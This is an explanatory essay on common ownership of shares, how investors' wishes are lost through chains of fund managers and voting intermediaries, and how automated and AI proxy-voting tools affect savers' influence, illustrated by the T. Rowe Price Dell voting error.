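The formula also has a problem when the large holder is a layer in a chain, because it treats the fund manager as the owner of the shares, although the manager gains only through fees. Suppose those fees eventually come to 1% of any rise in the shares' value, and the manager cares about nothing else. The fund's effective stake in each firm is then 0.2%, and f's weight on g falls from 0.31 to 0.004, because the founder still has 30% of f at stake. But g's weight on f stays at 1, because the smaller stake reduces the numerator and denominator by the same proportion.

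### Profit weights since 1980

Backus and colleagues calculated the weights for every pair of S&P 500 companies from 1980 to 2017, leaving out companies with a controlling shareholder or special share classes. Under proportional control, the average weight rose from just over 0.2 to almost 0.7, mainly because investors increasingly held similar portfolios. The average had reached 0.5 by 1999, before most of the growth of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street.

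Each weight depends on how much the two firms' owners overlap and how concentrated one firm's investors are compared with the other's. Relative concentration accounts for between a third and a half of the variation in the weights. In the example above, the overlap between f and g is the same in both directions, so the founder's stake in f causes the whole difference between 0.31 and 1.

Taken literally, the weights imply that by 2017 more than a tenth of S&P 500 companies had reason to shift profits to another company in the index. Backus and colleagues consider this unrealistic and conclude that the theory has serious gaps in how it explains corporate control. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is therefore good evidence about ownership, but it does not show that companies compete less than they did in 1980.

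### Airline fares

In a 2018 study in the *Journal of Finance*, Azar and colleagues tested the theory on US domestic flights from 2001 to 2014, treating each route as a separate market. For each route, they multiplied the market shares of every pair of airlines by the profit weights between them and added up the results. If f and g shared a route equally, the total would be 50 × 50 × (0.31 + 1), or about 3,270 points. The average in 2014 was about 2,500. Under its merger guidelines at the time, the government presumed that a merger adding more than 200 points in a concentrated market would increase market power.

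They then compared fares on the same route at different times, controlling for things such as fuel costs and low-cost competitors. Fares were 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership much more on some routes than on others, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with air fares. From that comparison, they estimated that common ownership raised fares by 10–12%, with about half a percentage point of that coming from the purchase itself. Only the largest shareholders mattered. The link with fares disappeared when Azar and colleagues assumed that investors outside each airline's top ten had all the control.

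Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) replied in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* that market shares, not ownership, explained the result. An airline that cuts fares gains passengers, so the measure can change with fares even if no stock changes hands. The link with fares disappeared when they held market shares fixed and let ownership vary, but it was strong when they used real market shares and made-up ownership.

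Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"*, found a flaw in this test. If two airlines each had a 50% share of a route and one left, the test set the departed airline's share to zero but left the other's at 50%. The supposedly fixed measure therefore fell whenever an airline left a route. Azar and colleagues rebuilt the measure using only airlines present in consecutive quarters, which looks like the right correction. Changes in ownership then again predicted changes in fares, more strongly than in the original study.

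It doesn't answer the other objections. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters, and the original study assumed that shareholders of bankrupt airlines kept control. In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, a summary of their reply, Dennis and colleagues say that the link weakens considerably if one assumes that those shareholders lost control or their claim on profits. Tecu, who co-wrote the original study, replies that leaving out the bankruptcies strengthens the result. Dennis and colleagues also found that investors report their voting authority inconsistently, so a votes map drawn from Form 13F may be unreliable. When they counted all shares as voting shares, the link was no longer statistically significant.

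Two teams tried to settle the matter by modelling how airlines set fares and passengers choose flights. According to Tecu, Pauline Kennedy and co-authors found no evidence of an effect, while Alex Park and Kyoungwon Seo found one.

The most interesting later result concerns which owners matter. An investor in the whole economy also owns the hotels and manufacturers that benefit when flying is cheap. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, work out that an airline's markup over cost is then proportional to:

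s + (1 − s) × a − b

Here s is the airline's market share, a is its average profit weight on rival airlines, and b is its average weight on firms in other industries. For an airline with a quarter of the market, the expression is 0.25 without common ownership. It rises to 0.625 if a is 0.5 and b is zero, but drops to 0.125 if both are 0.5. Competition can therefore be tougher when investors own shares in every firm than when they own only one.

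The fare data fit this pattern. Fares were higher where airlines shared more owners with each other, and lower where they shared more owners with other industries. Ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated overall with lower fares, though the association was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. So even if common ownership raises fares, index funds may not be responsible.

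### Breakfast cereal

Cereal should be a good place to find the effect, because four companies sell about 85% of it in the United States and their owners differ. The Kellogg Foundation, which is not diversified, held over 30% of Kellogg's in 2000 and just under 20% in 2017. Proportional control implies that Kellogg's values a dollar of General Mills' profits at 22 cents, and that General Mills values a dollar of Kellogg's profits at 60 cents.

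Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry*, used store scanner data from 2007 to 2017 to estimate how shoppers switch between brands. From these estimates they calculated the markup each theory predicts, then subtracted it from the price to get the cost of making each cereal. If a theory is right, the costs it implies should not move with things that affect only markups. For example, the price of rice affects what competitors charge but not the cost of making Wheaties, which contains no rice.

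The theory that each company maximizes its own profits fitted the data clearly better than the common-ownership theory. Backus and colleagues also ruled out that 30% or more of the common-ownership incentive reached prices. They could not reliably distinguish smaller effects from zero, so General Mills might still give Kellogg's profits a weight of up to about 0.18.

They also applied a measure like the airline study's to cereal. In a summary of the study, they report that an extra 1,000 points on the measure was associated with cereal prices 3–4% lower, compared with fares 2–3% higher for airlines. They think this suggests the measure is a poor fit for cereal, since it assumes that companies sell identical products and compete on quantity. Neither figure can therefore be safely applied to another industry.

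*Characteristics Design* (2026) shows in theory that commonly owned firms might make their products more different instead of cutting output, so the net effect of common ownership is unclear. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) estimates how much weight battery operators in an electricity market give to rivals' profits, and the suspected cause is shared bidding software. Evidence that a firm gives weight to its rivals' profits therefore does not by itself show that its shareholders are the reason.

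### The coal case

Texas and twelve other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) explains the two federal claims. Under the Clayton Act, the states say each manager used its shares in a way likely to reduce competition. Under the Sherman Act, they say the managers agreed to jointly pressure the coal companies.

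The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission backed the states' legal arguments in the agencies' first formal statement to a federal court on common shareholdings. On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed only three of the 21 counts, Legal Newsline reported. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), the judge relied on allegations that the managers had joined climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, met coal executives and voted the same way on disclosure. The managers deny colluding.

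The ruling only allows the states to try to prove their case. In December 2025, Columbia Law School noted that the court had not yet considered the economics, which are disputed. The states point out in their complaint that profits at Peabody, a coal producer, rose by $1.59 billion while its output fell by 25.5%. S&P Global (2025) gives other explanations, including transport problems and the long time it takes to open a mine. In May 2026, BlackRock and State Street were still trying to narrow the suit. They argued, according to Law360, that the path from their investments to electricity bills runs through "multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties".

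The states allege meetings, commitments and an agreement, none of which the profit-weight theory requires, so a win for them would not confirm the theory. Legal pressure on investors who work together is growing. In October 2026, the SEC warned that joining forces to influence companies could bring more scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*. Such warnings may discourage joint campaigns, but an airline's managers can still look up who owns their competitors.

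### Owner, customer and worker

Savers are also customers and workers, so higher profits can leave them worse off. Suppose the nurse has $40,000 in an index fund, of which 0.5%, or $200, is in airlines. Weaker competition raises fares by 5% and gives the airlines extra yearly profits worth 2% of their market value. The nurse's share of those profits is $4 a year. If the nurse spends $600 a year on flights, the higher fares cost an extra $30. A saver who spends the same amount on flights would need $300,000 in the fund to break even.

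The nurse could also lose as a worker, because hospital companies owned by the same investors have less reason to outbid each other for staff. Azar and Vives's model leaves this out by assuming a competitive labour market. It also puts workers and the people who receive profits in separate groups, so it includes no one who, like the nurse, belongs to both.

A profit weight should therefore not count as savers' influence in tracing. If every saver in the fund decided that cheap flights mattered more than returns, the stakes and control weights in the formula would stay the same. The managers would still be responding to what they assume shareholders want. It is better to report the profit weight on a separate line, as a range across several assumptions about control.

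The same conflict affects surveys that try to find out what savers want before estimating a fund's pass-through rate. The nurse might favor higher returns from airline shares and oppose higher fares, even if the same decision would produce both.

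## How losses of control compound from layer to layer

A pass-through rate describes a single layer, and most savers are several layers away from the companies they own. The 100% figure for the test chain depends on directors doing exactly what the shareholder above them wants. If the directors of A, B and C each carry out only 90% of the wishes that reach them, about 73% of what the person wants still happens at C (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

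*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) gave the standard account of how losses of control compound in companies with several levels of managers. It defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If the same fraction a survives every step, aⁿ survives n steps. If each board in a chain followed 90% of the wishes passed down to it, three boards would carry out 72.9% of the original person's wishes, and ten would carry out about 35%.

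In Williamson's model, losses of control occur even when no one disobeys. His main evidence was a set of experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture from one to the next. In one series, 18 people each copied the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl ended up as a recognizable cat. Participants often believed that they had left out nothing important. Williamson expected larger losses when subordinates also have aims of their own.

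Williamson used the formula to explain why companies don't grow forever. If every manager has ten subordinates and 90% of control survives each step, adding a level multiplies the number of production workers by ten and the wage bill by about ten, but useful output by only nine. Eventually a new level costs more than it brings in.

Adding a level can sometimes preserve more control. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) points out that a manager with fewer subordinates can spend more time on each. A hundred workers need two steps if each manager has ten subordinates and three if each has five. If each step preserves 90% of the instructions in the first case and 95% in the second, 81% get through the two steps and 85.7% get through the three. An index fund manager that votes at more than 13,000 companies is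 an extreme case of a short chain in which one layer gives very little attention to each company.

How much control is lost probably also depends on the kind of instruction. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare control over what staff produce with control over how they behave. Control over output passed through three levels with relatively little loss, but control over behaviour showed almost no consistency between levels. Questionnaires are only indirect evidence of whether an instruction arrives. Still, if ownership chains are similar, a saver's wish for higher returns should survive better than a wish about how a company treats its suppliers.

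### When supervision stops the losses

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied that losses don't have to build up if their cause is shirking. Mookherjee (2009) sets out the argument in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this research. Suppose an owner can get ten workers to work 90% of the time by checking on them without warning and docking the pay of anyone caught idle. The owner can use the same checks and wages to get ten supervisors to work 90% of the time. If each supervisor has nine workers instead of ten, each worker faces as many checks as before and works just as hard. The owner can repeat this at any number of levels, and the workers at the bottom will still work 90% of the time.

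Occasional checks work only if they come as a surprise. If employees know when they will be watched, they work only then, so someone has to watch them all the time. Ten employees working a 40-hour week then need 400 hours of supervision. The supervisors also need someone to watch them for those 400 hours, and the owner doesn't have that much time.

In a 1994 model, Qian restored the limit by multiplying the efforts of everyone in the chain, so three levels each working at 90% produce 72.9% of the full result. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's idleness should matter if the workers are working. Whether it matters depends on the supervisor's role, because losses multiply across layers that relay instructions but not necessarily across layers that only check. A pension trustee who seldom checks the fund manager does no harm as long as the manager votes as instructed,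 but a trustee who misunderstands what members want gives the manager the wrong instruction.

Calvo and Wellisz also assumed that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole dropped this assumption in 1986 and let the worker bribe the supervisor to hide evidence. The owner can prevent the bribe by rewarding the supervisor for revealing the evidence, but this costs money, and the worker usually ends up with weaker incentives.

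Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that a 1981 paper by Camacho and White mathematically refuted Calvo and Wellisz's result. Mookherjee treats the result as sound and cites later models that reach it under more realistic assumptions. Either way, the result concerns effort, and people who work hard can still distort a message as they pass it on.

### Multiply, or cap at the weakest link?

Suppose that, out of 100 decisions, three layers would spoil 10, 20 and 30 respectively. The number that survives all three depends on whether the layers spoil the same decisions.

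| Which decisions the layers spoil | Calculation | Decisions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones, as far as possible | smallest of 90, 80 and 70 | 70 |
| Independent of each other | 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 50.4 |
| Different ones, as far as possible | 100 − 10 − 20 − 30 | 40 |

The weakest layer therefore sets an upper limit on the share of decisions that survive the whole chain. A layer that passes 70% spoils 30 of every 100 decisions whatever the other layers do, so no more than 70 can survive unless somebody repairs the damage. Taking the minimum along the chain had little basis as a rule for share stakes, but for intentions it gives a true upper limit. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the losses, or zero if the losses add up to more than 100%.

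The range of possible outcomes widens quickly as each layer passes on less control. Five layers that each pass on 95% preserve between 75% and 95% overall, and multiplying the five rates gives 77.4%, close to the minimum. Five layers that each pass on 80% could preserve anywhere from 0% to 80%, and multiplying the rates gives 32.8%.

In real chains, the losses at different layers can overlap almost completely or hardly at all. If the trustees, the fund manager and the directors all side with a company's management over executive pay, they spoil the same decisions, and the total loss is close to the loss at the worst layer alone. If the trustees misread members' views on the climate, the manager ignores their views on pay, and the directors ignore their views on suppliers, the losses add up and grow in a straight line with the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call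 it illogical to suppose that losses grow this way, because a layer can't spoil a message that is already spoiled, but that reason doesn't apply when every layer spoils different messages.

Multiplying the layers' rates always gives the right answer if each rate covers only the decisions that reached that layer intact. In the case where 70 decisions survive, the first layer passes 90 of 100, the second passes 80 of those 90, and the third passes 70 of those 80. The rates are 90%, 88.9% and 87.5%, and their product is 70%. The product can be wrong only when somebody measures each layer separately, over all decisions.

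The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument about government programmes. They multiplied the chances of approval at each stage and found it paradoxical that any federal programme succeeds. If a programme needs 50 approvals and each has a 95% chance, multiplying them gives a chance of under 8% that it gets all 50. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that their proof depended on its assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, found that Pressman and Wildavsky's pessimistic view was still common among policy makers, although researchers had hardly investigated it since the early 1980s.

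Programs succeed more often than the product implies partly because people try again. If each of the three layers gets a second, independent attempt at whatever it got wrong, their success rates rise from 90%, 80% and 70% to 99%, 96% and 91%. The product is then 86.5%, well above the weakest layer's original 70%.

### What a chain of relays can carry

Engineers face the same problem when a message passes through several noisy connections. Suppose a saver's yes or no reaches a company through five relays, and each one independently reports the opposite of what it received 5% of the time. All five get it right in 77.4% of cases. The right answer also arrives when two or four relays make a mistake, because the mistakes cancel, and this raises agreement with the saver to about 79.5%. EPFL's *Homework 8* (2020), a problem sheet from the Swiss technical university, gives the general formula for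 n relays with error rate p:

chance of a wrong answer = ½ × (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

Agreement of 79.5% overstates the saver's influence, because a coin toss would agree half the time. If the saver switches from no to yes, the chance that a yes arrives rises from 20.5% to 79.5%, and this 59-point rise is the saver's influence. A relay with a 5% error rate behaves like one that repeats the answer it receives 90% of the time and tosses a coin the other 10%. The saver's answer therefore affects the result only if all five relays repeat it, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59%.

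Agreement rates on yes-or-no questions are easy to confuse with shares passed on intact, and the difference can change an estimate a lot. If the figures of 90%, 80% and 70% were agreement rates, the layers' influence would be 80%, 60% and 40%, and the product would be 19% instead of 50.4%.

Information theory limits how much information such a chain can carry. A relay whose only source is the message it receives can't add information about the original, so a chain can't carry more than its worst relay and usually carries less. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) examines how noisy steps strictly reduce the information that gets through. A bit is the information in one fully reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A relay with a 5% error rate can carry at most 0.71 bits per answer, and five such relays in a row, each repeating what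 it receives, can carry about 0.27.

A chain can get close to its worst relay's capacity, but only if the relays do a lot of work. Subramanian, Vellambi and Land (2013), in *Information Loss due to Finite Block Length in a Gaussian Line Network*, note that this limit is reachable if messages can be arbitrarily long. According to Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti (2007), in *On Capacity of Line Networks*, every relay then has to reconstruct the original from a long, partly redundant message and encode it again. If the relays work only with messages of a fixed length, the information that reaches the far end of a chain like this one falls towards zero as the chain grows.

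Even a little redundancy helps, and it matters who uses it.

| What the relays do | Agreement after five relays |
|---|---|
| Repeat one answer | 79.5% |
| Repeat three copies, and the company at the end takes the majority | 89.1% |
| Take the majority of three copies at every relay, then send three new ones | 96.5% |

A pension plan could similarly have the fund manager repeat its members' instructions back to them for confirmation before voting, so that members can correct any mistake in time.

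The table also bears on a dispute over whether monitoring can stop errors from building up along a chain of command. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that it can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say it can't, because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. No copy can be more faithful than the first message, but a relay that compares three flawed copies can produce a more faithful version than any of them.

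### When the top can check the bottom

So far, instructions have only travelled down. An owner who can see what happened at the bottom may be able to correct it. If a share s of decisions survives the chain, and the owner finds and corrects a share c of the failures, the final share is:

s + (1 − s) × c

With s at 50.4%, correcting half the failures raises the total to 75.2%, above the weakest link's 70%. Correcting about 40% of them is enough to match that 70%. The layers' own rates don't include correction, so neither their product nor their minimum can represent it. One can calculate the product and then add the corrected share.

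The correction is often weaker than the formula suggests. If the owner finds every failure but must send corrections back through the same three layers, which spoil them at the same rates, c is only 50.4%. If the layer that made the mistake also writes the report, c may be close to zero. A separate route for reports and corrections is therefore valuable. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to explore remedies such as mentoring and a second, parallel hierarchy in organizations with 3 to 11 levels. If two separate chains each deliver 50.4% of instructions and fail independently, 75.4% of instructions get through at least one of them.

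Feedback can also worsen the loss of control. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss who gives orders and requests reports, with messages slightly garbled in both directions. A badly informed boss asks worse questions and so gets worse reports. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, and in the other two when they were run for longer. They conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable.

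This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. In an earlier version of the model, the reports got worse in proportion to the decline in the questions, and no collapse occurred. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn thought this unrealistic and made the reports deteriorate faster than the questions, which produced the collapses. They do cite memory experiments to support the change, and they say that the model proves nothing by itself. The model does show that a reporting loop needs some outside information, such as an independent audit, to keep early errors from feeding later ones.

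### A right that nobody uses

Trustees may go decades without dismissing a fund manager, either because their right to do so is worthless or because it works so well that no manager gives them a reason. In Qian's model, an employee caught slacking loses the whole wage, so everyone does the required work and the owner never has to punish anyone. Counting punishments would therefore wrongly suggest that the owner had no power.

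The threat of dismissal works if the chance of losing the job, multiplied by what the job is worth, exceeds the gain from ignoring instructions. Suppose a pension plan pays a manager $2 million a year, and the manager could win $100,000 of other business by voting with a company's directors against the trustees' wishes. A chance of dismissal above 5% is enough to make the manager follow the trustees' wishes. The same right to dismiss may not influence a manager who has thousands of clients and little fear of losing any one of them.

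Multiplying pass-through rates across layers can account for the power to dismiss a manager, provided the manager's rate is based on what the manager does and not on how often managers are dismissed. A method that takes the minimum across layers can use the same rate as a ceiling. The best evidence would be a change in the right itself, such as a plan gaining or losing the power to switch managers. If the manager's votes then move towards or away from the trustees' wishes, the difference is an estimate of the effect of the threat of dismissal.

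### Layers that amplify

Every layer so far has lost some control or at best passed all of it on, but a layer that gathers scattered holders can give them more weight than they would have alone. Suppose savers own 20% of a company through a fund that votes every share as they wish, and all the other shareholders vote. If the savers held the shares directly and voted 32% of them, as individual shareholders typically do, they would cast 7.4% of the votes. The fund gives them 20%, or 2.7 times as much.

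Pooling answers can also correct for errors in recording them. Suppose 101 pension members all want the same thing, but a confusing survey records each member's answer correctly only 60% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the majority of the recorded answers is right about 98% of the time. This is consistent with the ceiling on information, which applies to all the answers together. But if the survey misleads most members in the same direction, collecting more answers won't help.

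When savers disagree, a fund that casts all its votes for whatever most of them want concentrates their influence at the halfway point without adding to it. A change in savers' support affects the fund's vote only if it crosses that point, as in the Dutch pension fund's vote. Such a change moves the fund's whole 20%. If every saver voted directly, support would have to rise from zero to 100% to move the same 20%.

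A product can represent amplification if it includes a factor above 100%, such as 270% for savers who would otherwise mostly not vote. That factor applies to the savers as a group, and an individual saver may gain nothing from it. A minimum cannot represent amplification in a chain where another layer loses some control, because the factor above 100% is never the smallest.

### When some decisions matter more

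Whether a pass-through rate of 90% is reassuring depends on which decisions make up the other 10%. Suppose that 80 of every 100 decisions are routine and 20 are contested, and that each of three layers independently passes on all the routine decisions and half of the contested ones. Each layer then passes on 90% overall.

| Decisions | Rate at each layer | After three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (80) | 100% | 100% |
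| Contested (20) | 50% | 12.5% |
| All, multiplying the overall rates | 90% | 72.9% |
| All, adding up the two kinds | 90% | 82.5% |

Multiplying the layers' overall rates gives too low a total, because the layers all fail on the same kind of decision. The actual total, 82.5%, is still the wrong figure for an owner who cares mainly about contested decisions, because only one in eight of those gets through. The rate for the weakest layer, 90%, is even less informative.

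Both rules work better when applied separately to each kind of decision. One can then weight the results by importance. If a contested decision matters ten times as much as a routine one, the 20 contested decisions have a total weight of 200 and the 80 routine ones a total weight of 80. The chain then preserves (80 + 25) ÷ 280, or 37.5%, of what the owner cares about. The weights are a matter of judgment, and a nurse and a fund manager would probably choose different ones.

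## What changes when a layer is automated

A layer is automated when software or AI makes its decisions or determines them in practice. Shareholder voting has had such layers for years, because a large fund manager votes on tens of thousands of proposals and can't give each one much thought. How much influence people keep depends largely on what they use the software to do.

| Job | People keep their influence if | They lose it if |
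|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a standing instruction | they can change the instruction before it takes effect | it goes out of date, or a default replaces it |
| Recommending a decision | they weigh the advice and sometimes reject it | approval becomes a habit |
| Deciding | they choose its aim, see the results and can reverse them | nobody can tell whether a decision was wrong |

A program can move from one row to another without any change to its code. Once portfolio managers stop rejecting a tool's recommendations, for example, the tool in effect decides the votes.

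### How T. Rowe Price voted for a deal it opposed

In February 2013, the board of the computer maker Dell agreed to sell the company to a group that included its founder, Michael Dell. The fund manager T. Rowe Price thought the price was far too low and publicly opposed the deal. Delaware law gave its clients a remedy called appraisal, in which shareholders ask a court for the fair value of their shares. Shareholders lose this right if they vote for the deal. *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc.* (Laster, 2016), the court opinion on the clients' claim, reconstructs how T. Rowe's own voting system caused them to lose that right.

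Cede & Co., the depository's nominee, was the registered holder of the clients' shares and so had the legal right to vote them. The depository passed that right to State Street, the shares' custodian bank, and State Street gave Broadridge a power of attorney to cast the votes. Broadridge had to follow T. Rowe's instructions. T. Rowe's staff entered these in an online system belonging to the voting adviser ISS, which sent them to Broadridge.

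Whenever ISS's system announced a meeting, T. Rowe's own software filled in the votes that the firm's standard policy called for, and portfolio managers could keep or change them. The standard vote was "for" on a merger that the company's management supported.

| Date (2013) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July | ISS's system creates a ballot for Dell's meeting on 18 July, and T. Rowe's software fills in "for" |
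| 16 July | Six portfolio managers have decided to oppose the deal, so staff enter "against" in both systems, and ISS confirms this by email |
| 18 July to 12 August | Dell postpones the meeting three times, and each time a T. Rowe specialist checks that both systems still have "against" |
| 4 September | ISS's system creates a new ballot, which replaces the old one and deletes its instructions, and T. Rowe's software fills in "for" |
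| 9 September | ISS sends "for" to Broadridge |
| 12 September | Dell's shareholders approve the deal, with the clients' shares among the votes in favour |

The clients had about 31 million shares, less than 2% of the company. The deal passed by 1,013 million votes to 400 million. If the clients' shares had counted against it, the vote would have been about 982 million to 431 million, with a majority of all Dell's shares still in favor. The mistake therefore didn't change the outcome, but it ended the clients' claim.

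The court ruled against them on 11 May 2016. Less than three weeks later, it valued Dell at $17.62 a share, compared with the $13.75 the buyers had offered. In June, T. Rowe Price (2016) announced that it would pay the clients up to about $194 million. About $120 million of that was the price difference on 31 million shares, and most of the rest was interest. Settlements later cut the expected cost to about $166 million, according to T. Rowe Price's *Form 8-K* (2016).

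### Which link failed, and why nobody noticed

The failure happened on 4 September, when the two systems together replaced a decision by six people with a default. Every later link worked as designed. ISS sent the instruction it had on file, Broadridge passed it on, and the inspector counted it. T. Rowe's contract with ISS required votes at 99% of meetings to match its instructions, and by that standard the Dell vote was presumably a success. Each later layer would have had a measured pass-through rate of 100%, although the portfolio managers' wishes no longer had any effect.

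T. Rowe had been careful in July and August, but each of its three checks followed a postponement. The new ballot appeared 23 days after the last postponement, and nobody on the voting team logged in to ISS's system to look at it. T. Rowe's own system showed the July ballot next to the September one, so anyone who opened the July ballot by mistake would still have seen "against".

Firms further along the chain had even less chance of noticing. Broadridge reported each bank's votes as a total, so Dell couldn't see how T. Rowe's clients had voted. Cede had sent letters demanding appraisal for these shares from 12 July onwards, and then voted the same shares for the deal. Comparing the letters with the votes would have revealed the contradiction, but Cede was acting on separate instructions in each case and had no reason to compare them.

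The mistake came out eleven months later. US mutual funds have to publish their votes once a year, and in August 2014 eight of the funds reported that they had voted for the deal. ISS had produced the forms from its own records, and T. Rowe's staff had checked them before filing. Checking a form against the records behind it can't reveal an error that is in both. Outsiders noticed the mistake because they remembered that T. Rowe had opposed the deal.

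Leaving the ballot blank by default would have preserved the appraisal claim, which requires only that the shares not be voted in favour. Custodians generally can't vote on a merger without the client's instructions, but T. Rowe's software supplied an instruction that no person had given for that ballot. Voting "for" by default saves work on hundreds of routine mergers, but a sensible system would wait for a person to confirm any ballot that someone had already changed.

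T. Rowe's payments gave the clients roughly the money they would have won, but did not change the votes. Payment can often make up for an owner's lost claim on profits, but it cannot restore a lost say in a decision.

### Standing instructions for small shareholders

American companies can now let individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, reports that the SEC's staff first cleared such a programme for Exxon Mobil in September 2025. A letter to Tesla on 29 September 2026 extended the clearance to any company that runs its programme as Tesla plans to.

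The conditions are in letters such as the SEC's *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026), which the bank received a day before Tesla received its own. Shareholders can leave the programme at no cost and can override the instruction on any proposal. They still receive the papers for every meeting, and the bank must remind them at least once a year that they are enrolled. Goldman also plans to invite employees to enrol, so it promised that enrolment would not affect pay or promotion.

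The appeal for companies comes from low turnout among individual investors, who vote about 30% of their shares, while institutions vote about 77%. At a company like Goldman, where individuals hold roughly 30 of every 100 shares, individuals would cast 9 votes at those rates and institutions 54. A shareholder proposal with 52% support would get about 33 of these 63 votes. Individuals leave their other 21 shares unvoted. If the owners of 7 of those shares signed up, the board would gain 7 votes and support for the proposal would fall to 47%.

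A shareholder who trusts the board and tells the company to follow it gets what they asked for. But on any particular question, those 7 votes depend on what the board wants, not on what the shareholders want, unless a shareholder reads the papers and steps in. The shareholder activist James McRitchie would prefer instructions based on investors' own priorities, such as limits on executive pay, and called the approved version "blatantly one-sided". On 8 October the SEC's staff said that companies need not offer such alternatives, though they may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. Few companies used these programmes in the 2026 voting season, so their effect should become clearer in 2027.

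### Software that recommends

JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, has replaced its outside voting advisers in the United States with AI. Saini (2026), in *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, reported in January that the firm would use an in-house tool called Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. According to a memo quoted in Romanek, in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, the tool also manages the votes and gives portfolio managers recommendations.

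The portfolio managers' influence depends on how often they disagree with the tool and act on that disagreement. If each meeting has ten items, 3,000 meetings produce 30,000 votes, and five minutes on each would take 2,500 hours. A large team could manage that, but busy people might approve most recommendations unread. The switch mainly moves influence from ISS and its rival Glass Lewis to JPMorgan. Savers gain more say only if the bank also feeds their wishes into the tool.

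American regulators accept AI as an adviser but are wary of letting it act alone. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that Brian Daly, the SEC official in charge of investment management, said in January that AI could help managers with votes, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment. Under guidance the SEC issued on 1 December, a manager with voting authority must have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that two days later the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said managers remain responsible for votes even when they use an advisory firm. This responsibility gives managers a reason to check their votes, but T. Rowe didn't notice its Dell vote despite being fully responsible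 for it.

A model can also follow written instructions loosely. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) had Meta's Llama model recommend votes on shareholder proposals, using each proposal's text, the arguments from both sides and ISS's published guidelines. Its recommendations matched those of ISS in 75% of cases. If mismatches are equally likely whether ISS recommends voting for or against, this is no better than copying ISS's answer half the time and tossing a coin the rest.

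ISS may be responsible for some of the mismatches. It sometimes gave advice that seemed to contradict its own rules, even where those rules allowed no exceptions. If a company had hired a governance consultant, ISS was also more likely to oppose a proposal that the model supported. Lee and Souther cautiously interpret this as a sign that companies may influence ISS's advice. The model's recommendations helped predict how shareholders voted, even after accounting for ISS's advice.

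Without guidelines, Llama still matched ISS in 71.7% of cases. The guidelines must therefore have changed at least 3.3% of its recommendations. They may have changed many more, since changes towards and away from ISS's advice cancel out in the overall match rate. Counting those changes directly is a better test of whether a model follows instructions, because a high match rate can come from what the model would have recommended anyway.

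The match was worst for guidelines that required ISS to judge case by case. Their share rose from less than 15% in earlier years of the study to nearly 45% in 2021. A vague instruction leaves more of the decision to the analyst or model that carries it out.

Public chatbots are even less consistent. For *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026), consultants at the communications firm Kekst CNC, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity how to vote in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. They repeated identical questions at different times and from different places, and in 38% of the contests a chatbot changed its recommendation at least once. The chatbots backed the company's candidates 37% of the time, although the companies won 59% of these contests. Gemini backed them 23% of the time and Perplexity 41%, so an investor's choice of chatbot could matter more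 than the investor's own views.

### When the software decides

Software that makes decisions needs an aim, and whoever chooses that aim has much of the influence. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) built a model whose aim is to raise the company's value. They trained it on shareholder votes at US companies since 2007. For each new proposal, it predicts how the share price would move over three days if the proposal passed and if it failed, then recommends the outcome with the better predicted price movement.

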